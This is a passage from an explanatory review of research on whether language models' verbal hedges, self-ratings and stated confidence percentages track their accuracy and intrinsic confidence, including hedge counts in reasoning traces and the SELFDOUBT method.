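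| Liu and colleagues | Requested, exactly one marker per answer | Yes-or-no and multiple choice | Nobody (each marker gets its observed accuracy) |
| Tao and colleagues | Requested if uncertain | Multiple choice with an explanation | A language model, from 0 to 1 |

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, by several of the same researchers as the 80-model study, makes it possible to isolate the effect of asking for hedges. The researchers gave each model the same questions twice, once with no mention of uncertainty and once with an instruction to hedge when uncertain. They scored the wording with the sentence mapper trained on human ratings. The table shows the AUROC on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions of which GPT-5 mini gets only about 20% right.

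| Model | Unprompted hedges | Requested hedges | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

Four of the six models had unprompted scores close to guessing, in line with Sadi and colleagues' result. The instruction raised every model's score, but Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.20 and GPT-5 only 0.02. So a study of requested hedges can't show how well a model warns users who ask an ordinary question. At least some models have information about their likely errors that they don't express unless asked, perhaps partly because of training.

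Refusals complicate these figures because they aren't evidence about the hedges in the answers a model does give. The researchers counted a reply such as "I don't know the answer" as an answer with zero confidence, which raises the AUROC if the model refuses questions it would have got wrong. Sadi and colleagues left such replies out. GPT-5 mini's unprompted score fell from 0.76 on SimpleQA to 0.54 on NQ-Open, which has easier questions, and fewer refusals could be part of the reason.

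The task affects how well hedges separate correct from incorrect answers, even when the request is worded similarly. Llama 4 Maverick's requested hedges had an AUROC of 0.57 on SimpleQA and 0.75 in the 80-model study, where the model also judged its own replies. Claude 3.5 Haiku scored almost the same in both, 0.71 and 0.72. Tao and colleagues found that hedges worked over 10% better in subjects such as maths and physics than in law and history. A model can hedge because a step in a calculation doesn't work, but there may be no such sign when it recalls a date imperfectly. A model's explanation also gives a judge more text to score, and *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) reports that words such as "might" are more frequent in incorrect reasoning than in correct reasoning. Since the prompt in the 80-model study allowed only a letter in the answer line, most of the hedges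 in the judged replies must have been in the explanations.

The scoring method also limits the result. A three-level code leaves most pairs of answers tied, while a score from 0 to 1 can rank two unhedged answers by small differences in tone. The finer score could therefore have a higher AUROC on the same replies. But a user may not notice those differences, and a judge may be responding to something other than confidence.

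The ranking of hedges, percentages and token probabilities differs across these studies. For gpt-oss-120b, token probabilities had a higher AUROC than requested hedges on all three sets of factual questions, but on average across the 80 models, requested hedges had the higher AUROC. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's output, on four models and four datasets. No method was best on every model and dataset, but methods that combined several signals usually did well. Wang and Zhang warn that the confidence a model expresses may reflect a learned style of communication rather than its knowledge.

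The right test depends on how people will use the hedges. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot warns ordinary users should count unprompted hedges separately in right and wrong answers, and report refusals as a third category. A developer who controls the prompt can request hedges and a percentage confidence in the same reply, then test both on questions like those the system will receive.

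## Testing hedges against the model's own confidence

A model's hedges can accurately convey its confidence without predicting its errors. If a model repeats its wrong answers as consistently as its right ones, its hedges can match its intrinsic confidence perfectly and still have an AUROC of 0.5 against an answer key. Checking whether hedges are faithful requires a separate test that compares them with how consistently the model gives each answer.

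Yona and colleagues argue that faithful calibration is also a more reasonable requirement than factual calibration. A model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones could become factually calibrated only by hedging all of them equally, which is useless to a reader. They also imagine a model trained on conspiracy forums that strongly favours a false claim. Factual calibration would require it to write something like "I think so, but I'm really not sure", which misrepresents its confidence, while faithful calibration would require it to state the falsehood flatly. A researcher studying the model may want the flat statement, but someone asking it for medical advice would be better off with the hedge.

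### From one claim to a whole model

Suppose a model writes "It is Saturn", and 4 of 10 new samples name another planet. Its intrinsic confidence is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. The flat statement has a decisiveness of 1, so the gap is 0.4 and the faithfulness score is 0.6. If the model had written "It is probably Saturn", and readers took "probably" to mean 70%, the gap would be 0.1 and the score 0.9. A hedge that readers took to mean 20% would score 0.6 again, so the score doesn't show whether the model hedged too little or too much.

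Averaging these scores over many questions inflates the result for models that are usually confident. A model that never hedges and has an average confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9, even though its wording doesn't change with its confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence, average the scores within each group, and weight the groups equally. They call the result cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation). On this measure, a model that never hedges scores 0.5, because the gaps between its wording and its confidence are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

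"Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?" treats a cMFG of 0.5 as the baseline for wording that is unrelated to confidence, but such wording can score higher. If a model hedged every answer so that it sounded 50% sure, the gap between its decisiveness and its confidence would range from 0 to 0.5 and average 0.25, for a cMFG of 0.75. A score above 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that hedges track the model's confidence, unless decisiveness also rises with confidence.

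The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of Gemini on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, and on Natural Questions, which consists of queries from real users. They tried four prompts. The table shows the cMFG of the two strongest models:

| Prompt | Gemini Ultra, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | Gemini Ultra, Natural Questions | GPT-4, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
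| Answer the question | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Be less specific if uncertain | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Hedge if uncertain | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Hedge if uncertain, with examples | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

With the plain prompt, none of the five models hedged, although even the best had an average confidence of only about 0.8 on PopQA. Asking the models to hedge helped Gemini Ultra most, but its score of 0.70 is still below what the uniform hedge would score, and adding examples removed the gain. Decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, so the models hedged some answers that they repeated consistently and gave some inconsistent answers without hedging.

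Asking the models to hedge also changed their answers. In five of the ten random pairs that Yona and colleagues print, the hedged answer differs at least partly from the plain one. Asked who wrote the film *The Dress*, a model named Harold Pinter, but when told to hedge it said "probably" Alex van Warmerdam. A test should therefore compare a hedged answer with the model's confidence in that answer, because its confidence in the plain answer may be quite different.

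These results are now mainly of historical interest. The complete absence of hedges no longer holds for models in general, because some newer models, including the five open-weight models in the previous section, hedge without being asked.

### Letting the model set its own meanings

The faithfulness score assumes that a hedge means what people take it to mean. But a model could write "perhaps" whenever its confidence is about 0.9, and anyone who knew the habit could still interpret the word correctly. Liu and Cohan tested whether models use markers consistently in this weaker sense. For each marker they calculated the marker internal confidence (MIC), the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it:

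MIC of a marker = sum of intrinsic confidence over the sentences with the marker ÷ number of those sentences.

If "likely" appears in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, its MIC is 0.7. Each word has a separate MIC for each model and dataset. MIC resembles the marker confidence that Liu and colleagues calculated from right and wrong answers, but it doesn't require an answer key.

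The researchers tested 13 models: three versions of Gemini, three sizes of GPT-5, five sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama models. The 11 datasets cover obscure facts, science exams, common misconceptions, unanswerable questions, logical inference and spotting made-up answers. In the system prompt, the researchers instructed the models to hedge and to use at most one marker per sentence. They estimated confidence from 20 new responses to each question and kept only markers that appeared at least ten times. Raising that minimum to 100 made little difference to the overall pattern.

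Their seven metrics answer different questions about the resulting values:

| Metric | What it measures | Range over 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| ID-MAE | How far the confidence of new sentences is from the marker's MIC, on the same dataset | 0.08 to 0.16 |
| CD-MAE | The same distance when the MIC comes from a different dataset | 0.12 to 0.29 |
| M-AvgCV | How much one marker's MIC varies between datasets, relative to its average | 0.11 to 0.40 |
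| D-AvgCV | How much different markers' MICs vary within a dataset, relative to their average | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| MRC | Whether markers keep the same order from one dataset to another, where 1 is the same order | 0.32 to 0.90 |
| MAC | Whether a marker's MIC is higher on datasets where the model is more accurate | 0.07 to 0.70 |
| MCC | Whether a marker's MIC is higher on datasets where the model's cMFG is higher | −0.66 to 0.68 |

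A model with a stable vocabulary would have low values on the first three metrics and a high MRC. It would also need a reasonably high D-AvgCV, because a model that used every marker at the same confidence would be stable but uninformative. MAC and MCC help explain why the values change. A high MAC suggests a marker's value depends on how hard the questions are.

### Stable within a dataset, less so across datasets

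The next table gives the two error measures for each model, followed by the agreement on order with and without plain assertions.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, different dataset | Order agreement | Order agreement, hedged sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
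| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

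*"Hedged sentences only" leaves out sentences without a marker. A few of the remaining markers may be boosters.*

Within a dataset, the errors are about as small as the method allows, at least for the better models. Suppose a model's true confidence in every "likely" sentence is 0.8. With 20 samples per sentence, chance alone would make the estimates miss 0.8 by about 0.07 on average. The measured errors are 0.08 to 0.16, so little of the better models' error can come from their own inconsistency.

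For every model, the error is higher when the MIC comes from a different dataset, and for GPT-5 it more than doubles. The order of the markers looks stable when plain assertions are included, but leaving them out makes it less stable for 11 of the 13 models, with Qwen3 32B dropping from 0.88 to 0.27. Most of the apparent agreement came from the models being more confident when they didn't hedge than when they did, which doesn't show that they distinguish "probably" from "possibly".

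A model can have low errors and still use its markers badly. If a model were completely consistent on every question, each marker would have an MIC of 1 and both errors would be zero, even if it chose its hedges at random. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the lowest errors in the table, but its markers differ very little in confidence and have almost no stable order. Liu and Cohan found that larger models generally had lower errors but didn't separate their markers any better. Part of that pattern could arise because stronger models are more consistent, which would push all the MIC values closer to 1.

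### How far apart are "probably" and "possibly"?

Liu and Cohan conclude from the low D-AvgCV values that a model's confidence hardly differs from one marker to another. But the values are less clearly low when compared with human judgments. In a survey they cite, readers assigned probabilities to 16 expressions. The medians for the eight from "about even" to "almost certain" range from 0.50 to 0.95, and their variation relative to their average is about 0.19, which is close to the D-AvgCV values of most of the models. Including expressions such as "unlikely" would raise the human figure a great deal, but they make little sense attached to an answer the model has just chosen.

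The values for individual markers are more revealing. These are from Qwen3 32B:

| Marker | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | PopQA (obscure facts) | HaluEval (yes or no) | WNLI (yes or no) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probably" | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "likely" | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| "might" | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| "possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

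The model's confidence often depends more on the dataset than on the marker it uses. It is more confident when it writes "possibly" about school science in SciQ than when it writes "probably" about an obscure film in PopQA. A reader who learned what the markers mean on one kind of question would therefore misread them on another. People take "likely" to mean about 70%, so the word slightly overstates this model's confidence on PopQA and greatly understates it on SciQ.

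Within 10 of the 11 datasets, however, "might" and "possibly" both have lower values than "probably" and "likely". The gap is wide on the two yes-or-no tasks in the table and narrow on most of the others. On PopQA, "probably" and "possibly" differ by 0.16, but confidence typically varies by about as much among sentences that use the same word, so a single "possibly" is weak evidence about the answer it qualifies. This model's low agreement of 0.27 is probably due more to its other markers than to these four.

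Liu and Cohan also plotted the distribution of MICs and found that it tends to have several separate peaks in larger models. This fits a vocabulary with a few broad levels of confidence, much like the groups that the accuracy tests suggested.

The prompt may explain some of the drift between datasets. It included an instruction to convey uncertainty by "precisely hedging" and another that began "Provide only your hedged answer". A model could follow that second instruction only by hedging, even when it was fully confident in its answer to a science question. For example, Qwen3 32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks was "likely" carbon dioxide, although its intrinsic confidence was 1. Without the instruction it might have used no marker, and "likely" might then have had a lower value that varied less between datasets. The limit of one marker per sentence probably matters less, although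 it rules out some expressions of strong doubt.

### Thirty models rate themselves from 0 to 10

Self-ratings allow a similar comparison without having to interpret words. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families to answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. Sixteen were base models, trained only to continue text, and 14 were instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests.

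On eight tasks with fixed answer options, such as judging grammar or picking a paraphrase, the researchers compared the ratings with the probability the model gave to its chosen option. On two tasks with free-form answers, they used semantic entropy instead. They sampled five answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the probability was spread over the groups, with a wider spread meaning lower confidence.

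On the eight tasks with fixed options, the correlation between rating and probability averaged 0.135 across individual questions, so each measure explained less than 2% of the variation in the other. The correlation rose to 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues compared the averages for each combination of model, task and prompt. Much of that increase came from pooling instruction-tuned models with other models, which had lower averages on both measures. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was close to zero.

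Many models gave nearly every answer a high rating, which limits how well the ratings can track anything. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher question-by-question correlation than base models (0.17 compared with 0.12, a difference that could be chance), but their ratings were further from their actual accuracy (an ECE of 0.29 compared with 0.19). On the free-answer tasks, the correlation between instruction-tuned models' ratings and semantic entropy, reversed so that higher means more confident, was between 0.15 and 0.59 for trivia questions but never above 0.25 for questions about a passage.

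The tone of the prompt changed the ratings without making them more informative. In a test on three models, praise such as "You are a genius" raised the average rating from 8.4 to 8.8 and lowered the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the ratings and weakened the correlation. Telling the models to base their ratings on their internal probabilities had no clear effect.

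These are ratings rather than hedges, so the result can't show that hedges would do equally badly. The models are also fairly small, and some date from 2023. But the ratings have the same problem as a vocabulary in which every marker has nearly the same MIC. If a model gives most of its answers a 9, or calls most of them "likely", the reader can't tell which ones it was more confident in.

A small experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that finer distinctions in confidence may be useful. They sampled 16 answers per question from GPT-4.1 nano. The most common answer was right 73% of the time. Giving more weight to answers that the model labelled "Very confident" than to those it labelled "Moderately confident" or "Uncertain" raised accuracy to 75%, and weighting answers by a confidence score from 0 to 10 raised it to 78%. The experiment used one small model and a different prompt for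 each method, so the advantage of scores over words may not hold elsewhere.

### What repeated sampling can miss

Repeated sampling can't detect an error that the model makes every time, such as always giving the wrong answer "Jupiter". A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show how often the model makes such errors.

Liu and Cohan had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each sentence was consistent with each new response, and its verdicts matched human labels on 98% of 300 examples. But their prompt gives the judge the whole sentence, including the hedge. "It might be Saturn" is arguably consistent with a response that names Jupiter, while "It is Saturn" isn't. If the judge treats hedges this way, weak markers get MICs that are too high, and all the markers look more alike. Qwen3 32B's sentence "I am uncertain that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, Serbia" got a confidence of 1. Either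 the model's other responses agreed about Belgrade, or the judge accepted the sentence because it commits to so little. The human labellers followed the same instruction as the judge, so their agreement with it doesn't rule this out. Yona and colleagues avoid the problem by first extracting the claim without its hedge.

Details that appear in only one response are also hard to score. If a model adds a composer's birthplace to one answer and leaves it out of the other 20, those 20 neither support nor contradict it. A judge limited to yes or no may make the model look certain of a detail it mentioned once, or doubtful just because its other answers were brief. Liu and Cohan limited this problem by asking for short answers, but it could be large in essays and reports.

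Other measures of confidence can give different results. Two samples that say "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" don't contradict each other, so a contradiction test counts them as agreement. A version of semantic entropy that groups answers only if each implies the other would put them in separate groups and report more uncertainty. Token probabilities can give a third result. Researchers who find a poor match between hedges and confidence can repeat the comparison with a second measure, or with signals from inside the model, before concluding that the hedges are inaccurate.

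## Counting hedges in the reasoning before the answer

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often at much greater length than the answer. Hedges in the reasoning can carry different information from hedges in the answer. Suppose a model working on a geometry problem writes "maybe the triangle is equilateral", finds that the angles are 50, 60 and 70 degrees, and solves the problem another way. The "maybe" qualified an idea that the model dropped, so it is weak evidence of uncertainty about the answer.

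A trace can also contain doubts that the answer leaves out. A model might write "I'm stuck between B and C, so I'll guess B" while reasoning, and then reply "The answer is B". If this happens often, hedges in traces should help identify errors that the wording of the final answer does not. That wording leaves plenty of room for improvement, with an AUROC of only 0.56 in Sadi and colleagues' test.

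### Words that accompany wrong answers

In *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025) analysed reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two models from early 2025. The questions came from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 maths problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many subjects. The list of hedges included "might", "may", "could", "should" and "would", verbs such as "seems", and adverbs from "possibly" to "basically". For each trace, they calculated the share of sentences with at least one hedge and compared it with whether the answer was right.

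| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Correlation between hedging and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-MATH | DeepSeek-R1 | 72.5% | −0.24 |
| Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.1% | −0.14 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | DeepSeek-R1 | 9% | −0.10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9% | −0.04 |

Traces with more hedges ended in wrong answers more often in all four cases, but the relationship is weak. The strongest correlation accounts for only about 6% of the variation, and the weakest could be due to chance. Correlations shrink when nearly every answer is wrong, but that explains only part of the difference between the benchmarks. The models hedged more on the harder benchmark, in about 20% of sentences in a typical trace, compared with 10% on Omni-MATH.

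Some individual words were more informative than the overall rate. For each word, the researchers calculated

relative accuracy = accuracy of answers whose traces contain the word ÷ accuracy of all answers.

The last column below converts this into ordinary accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 on Omni-MATH, where it got 72.5% right overall.

| Word in the trace | Average relative accuracy | DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Omni-MATH |
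|---|---|---|
| "complexity" | 0.59 | 36% |
| "guess" | 0.67 | 30% |
| "stuck" | 0.70 | 37% |
| "likely" | 0.77 | 53% |
| "probably" | 0.77 | 57% |
| "possibly" | 0.80 | 55% |
| "could" | 0.91 | 63% |

The measure puts common words at a disadvantage, which may be why "could" looks like the weakest warning of a wrong answer. If a word occurs in almost every trace, the accuracy of those traces can't differ much from the overall accuracy. The accuracy of traces containing a rarer word, such as "stuck", can differ more. No word was a reliable sign of a right answer.

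Many of the words associated with errors don't express doubt. The 25 most consistent include "four", "per", "positions" and "combination", which suggest problems about counting and arranging things. Both models did worst at discrete mathematics, which includes such problems, with 58% and 55% right, compared with 78% and 76% in algebra. Some of the words therefore seem to indicate the type of problem, which a researcher could learn more directly from the question.

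Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tested a rule that predicts an error if any of the five worst words appears. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong Omni-MATH answers, the rule flagged 61% of the wrong answers and 31% of the right ones. A flag therefore doubles the odds of error, much as a hedge in a final answer does, but the rule catches a far larger share of the errors. The researchers picked the words using results on both benchmarks, so the test probably overstates how well the words predict errors. The rule also predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence percentages did, but the comparison put the percentages at a disadvantage because the researchers converted each one into a verdict by a weighted coin toss.

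### Comparing attempts at the same question

Hard questions can produce both more hedges and more errors, which would make the two correlate even if hedges didn't help identify which attempts at a question were wrong. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling*, controlled for difficulty by sampling 100 responses to each question and comparing the right ones with the wrong ones. They divided the number of markers by the length of the response so that longer responses didn't automatically score higher.

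In two smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, hedges such as "perhaps", "might" and "could" were more frequent in wrong responses than in correct ones, and so were "however", "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". This is better evidence than a correlation across questions, because the difficulty of the question was the same for the wrong and correct responses.

The difference in frequency doesn't show how well hedges would work as a warning. Wang and colleagues also trained a classifier on the markers, and it had F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.86 for the two models. F1 combines the share of the classifier's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds, and it depends heavily on how common positives are. If right answers counted as positives and 76% of a model's responses were right, a program that labeled every response right would also score 0.86.

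Other features of a trace can fail to predict accuracy when responses to the same question are compared. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* covers 14 models, many of which often wrote traces that were hard to read. Their traces were less readable on harder questions, but readability had no real correlation with accuracy among repeated responses to the same question.

*LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* finds a link between hedges and errors, using explanations that models wrote on request. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, labelled what teachers were doing in maths lessons, such as restating a student's answer. The prompt asked for a short reason with each label, so the 30,300 reasons aren't reasoning traces.

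One of the study's examples shows how counting hedges can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a wrong label and explained that the teacher was clarifying "the idea that the measurement might not be the whole volume". The researchers treat this "might" as a sign of the model's uncertainty, but it is part of the idea the teacher was clarifying. The word could still help to predict errors if speculative remarks are harder to label. A classifier that used all the words in the reasons correctly identified 81% of the labels as right or wrong, but it also learned from words such as "verbatim" and "classmate", so hedges alone can't explain its success.

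### SELFDOUBT's word lists

A fixed list may miss the expressions that a particular model prefers. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, therefore built a separate list for each model, along with a list of phrases that show the model checking its work. The procedure has four steps:

1. Four language models each list 50 words that an uncertain speaker uses and 50 that someone uses while testing an answer. Each model does this five times. A word survives if at least three of the four models include it in at least three of their five lists.
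2. An embedding model, a program that represents meanings as lists of numbers, ranks the surviving words by how close they are to the average of their group. The top ten become seeds. The hedge seeds include "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checking seeds include "check", "recheck" and "verifying".
3. The researchers collect 90 traces from the model they want to test and extract every phrase of one to three words that occurs in at least nine of them.
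4. Each phrase gets a score, which is its similarity to the average checking seed minus its similarity to the average hedge seed. Phrases with clearly positive scores go on the checking list, those with clearly negative scores go on the hedge list, and the rest go on neither.

None of these steps requires knowing which answers are right, so the 90 traces can be unlabelled. But the procedure still involves human judgement, because Pandey and colleagues chose each model's cut-off scores by inspecting how well the scores separated relevant phrases from subject vocabulary. When they moved the cut-offs up or down by as much as half, the AUROC of the resulting hedge measure varied by 0.126. With only 15 traces, the procedure found no markers for Claude, but results levelled off at about 60.

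### Dividing hedges by checks

Once a model has its two lists, a program counts the matches in each new trace and calculates the hedge-to-verify ratio:

ratio = number of hedges ÷ (number of checking phrases + 1).

A trace with six hedges and two checks has a ratio of 6 ÷ (2 + 1) = 2. With no checks the ratio would be 6, and with five checks it would be 1. The added 1 prevents division by zero. A trace with no hedges always has a ratio of 0, however often the model checks its work.

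The ratio counts a check as a sign of resolved uncertainty, so "Let me verify" has the same effect whether the calculation then works or fails. The ratio also ignores order, so a check at the start of a trace can offset a hedge at the end.

The full SELFDOUBT score combines the ratio with the percentage confidence that the model states after its answer. To put the two on the same scale, Pandey and colleagues measure each one in standard deviations from the model's average:

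score = (average ratio − ratio) ÷ standard deviation of ratios + (stated confidence − average confidence) ÷ standard deviation of confidence.

Suppose a model has an average ratio of 1.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an average confidence of 80% with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the trace with a ratio of 2 ends with a stated confidence of 85%, its score is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. A system that accepts answers with a score of at least 0 would send this one for checking.

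### Results on seven models

Pandey and colleagues tested the method on seven models and three benchmarks. Besides MMLU-Pro, they used GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BIG-Bench Hard, or BBH (varied reasoning tasks). They compared the scores with trace length, stated confidence and semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over models and benchmarks. The last two columns separate the four models with full traces from the three whose providers supplied only summaries.

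| Signal | All 21 combinations | Full traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELFDOUBT (ratio and stated confidence) | 0.790 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.788 |
| Ratio alone | 0.751 | 0.767 | 0.729 |
| Stated confidence alone | 0.745 | 0.748 | 0.742 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.741 | 0.757 | 0.720 |
| Trace length alone | 0.696 | 0.674 | 0.726 |

The ratio alone did about as well as semantic entropy, which takes roughly ten times as much computation. Adding stated confidence helped, and the combined score beat semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 combinations.

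Of 5,455 traces, 1,384 contained no phrase from the model's hedge list, and 1,330 of these (96.1%) led to the right answer. The models' overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies about 75% for traces with at least one hedge.

In a trace, the absence of hedges is more informative than their presence. About 95% of the wrong answers had a hedge somewhere in the trace, but so did about 70% of the right ones. A hedge therefore multiplies the odds of error by only about 1.4, while the absence of hedges multiplies them by about 0.17. The corresponding factors for the final answers in Sadi and colleagues' study were 2.2 and 0.85. Pooling the models probably exaggerates the figures for traces, because two of the larger models produced 60% of the traces without hedges.

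Much of the ratio's success comes from traces with no hedges. Without them, its AUROC falls to 0.698, below the 0.718 for stated confidence on the same answers. Whether a trace contains any hedges matters more than how many it contains relative to checks.

Pandey and colleagues turned these results into a two-stage filter. The first stage accepts hedge-free answers, unless the model produces too few of them. The second accepts any other answer whose combined score is above the model's average. The filter accepted 71% of the answers, and 89.7% of those were right.

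### Easy questions and short traces

A trace without hedges may just mean the question was easy. A model that immediately recalls the right formula is unlikely to write "maybe", and it would probably answer correctly on most other attempts too. Pandey and colleagues compared traces from different questions, so their result can't distinguish an easy question from a good attempt at a hard one.

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) provides some support for the easy-question explanation. After only a few tokens of reasoning, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity could predict whether it would succeed. The model has had little chance to hedge by then, so much of the information about its likely success may come from the question. David also found a selection effect when predicting success later in a trace. Models tend to finish easy questions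 sooner, so the traces still in progress come disproportionately from hard ones. The same effect could distort a count of hedges taken part-way through.

A reliable sign of easy questions is still useful to a company deciding which answers to check. It is less useful to a scientist whose questions are all difficult, because few of the traces would be hedge-free. Researchers could repeat Wang and colleagues' comparison to measure how much the signal depends on difficulty. They could sample each question 100 times and test whether its hedge-free traces lead to correct answers more often than its hedged traces.

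Trace length could also explain the link between hedges and wrong answers, since longer traces have more room for hedges. On Omni-MATH, accuracy fell by about 6% for DeepSeek-R1 and 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with each additional 1,000 words, although length made no clear difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning models' correct responses tended to be shorter than their incorrect responses to the same question. Their adjustment for length and the ratio's higher AUROC in Pandey and colleagues' test both suggest that hedges carry some information beyond length.

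Length is much easier to measure than hedging, and it requires no word list. SELFDOUBT's average advantage over trace length plus stated confidence was 0.014, not statistically significant (p = 0.15). It did significantly better on full traces but did worse in six of the nine combinations with summaries. A direct test of the hedge-free group would compare it with equally short traces that contain hedges.

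The 96% accuracy of hedge-free traces may also not hold for essays, computer code or open questions about facts. Pandey and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as multiple choice, although a few of the BBH tasks ask for a number, a sorted list or missing brackets. A model choosing from listed options can reach the right answer by elimination or luck, and its hedges may be about options it rejects.

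### Correcting the answer key

The researchers report an even higher accuracy of 99.4% for hedge-free traces after a manual check. One person re-examined the 54 answers that the benchmarks had marked wrong, attributed 30 to faulty answer keys or grading, such as a program rejecting "false" because the key had "False", and judged another 16 questions ambiguous. That left eight clear errors. Excluding the ambiguous questions, 1,376 of 1,384 answers were correct, which gives the 99.4%. Counting the ambiguous cases as errors would give 98.3%.

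The original score of 96.1% is safer to use than the corrected 99.4%. The correction could only raise the score, because nobody re-examined the 1,330 answers that the benchmarks had marked right, even though a faulty answer key can also mark wrong answers right. Nobody applied the correction to the hedged traces either, and their accuracy would presumably rise too, so 99.4% can't be compared with their uncorrected accuracy.

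### "But", "wait" and changes of direction

Cue words such as "wait" and "alternatively" seem to mark places where a model changes its approach. In *TrigReason*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026) use a fixed list of these words, including "hmm", to decide when a small reasoning model needs help. If words from the list appear in several consecutive steps, a larger model takes over for a while. Requiring several steps in a row reduces the influence of any single word.

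Counting cue words from a fixed list can overcount or undercount changes of approach in a model's reasoning. In "the sum is even, but we need a multiple of four", the word "but" adds a condition without changing the approach. "Wait" can introduce a quick check that confirms the previous step. A model can also abandon its approach without using a cue word, for example by writing "Let's use coordinates".

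In *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), researchers from Zhejiang University and Ant Group looked for changes of direction in a model's reasoning without relying on cue words. They used attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. When a model retracts a step and starts again, much of the later text draws on that point, which produces a peak in long-range attention. Traces with more of these turning points tended to end in wrong answers. The method needs access to the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't apply it to closed models.

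Some mistakes contain no hedges for a word count to find. Zhao and colleagues studied 160 traces from small models on ten problems that larger models solved much more often. They found clearly faulty steps in 93 traces. Of those steps, 94.6% consisted mostly of tokens the model had given a probability of at least about 0.95, compared with 38.1% of all steps. The researchers suggest that the small models were completing familiar patterns mechanically. Hedges can also have high probability, but this result is a reason to expect some serious errors in fluent, unhedged passages.

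### Hedges in summarised traces

Companies that sell access to reasoning models often show users a summary of the trace instead of the full text. A summary might replace "maybe B, no, wait, perhaps C" with "I compared B and C and chose C", which removes both hedges. It could also add a hedge, for instance by saying that an idea "might" work.

The results for individual models show how much the count can vary:

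| Model | Available text | Hedge-free traces | Right answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Full trace | 31 of 722 (4%) | 90% |
| Qwen3 14B | Full trace | 77 of 794 (10%) | 96% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Full trace | 233 of 771 (30%) | 96% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Full trace | 205 of 798 (26%) | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Summary | 425 of 797 (53%) | 98% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Summary | 406 of 798 (51%) | 95% |
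| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Summary | 7 of 775 (1%) | 57% |

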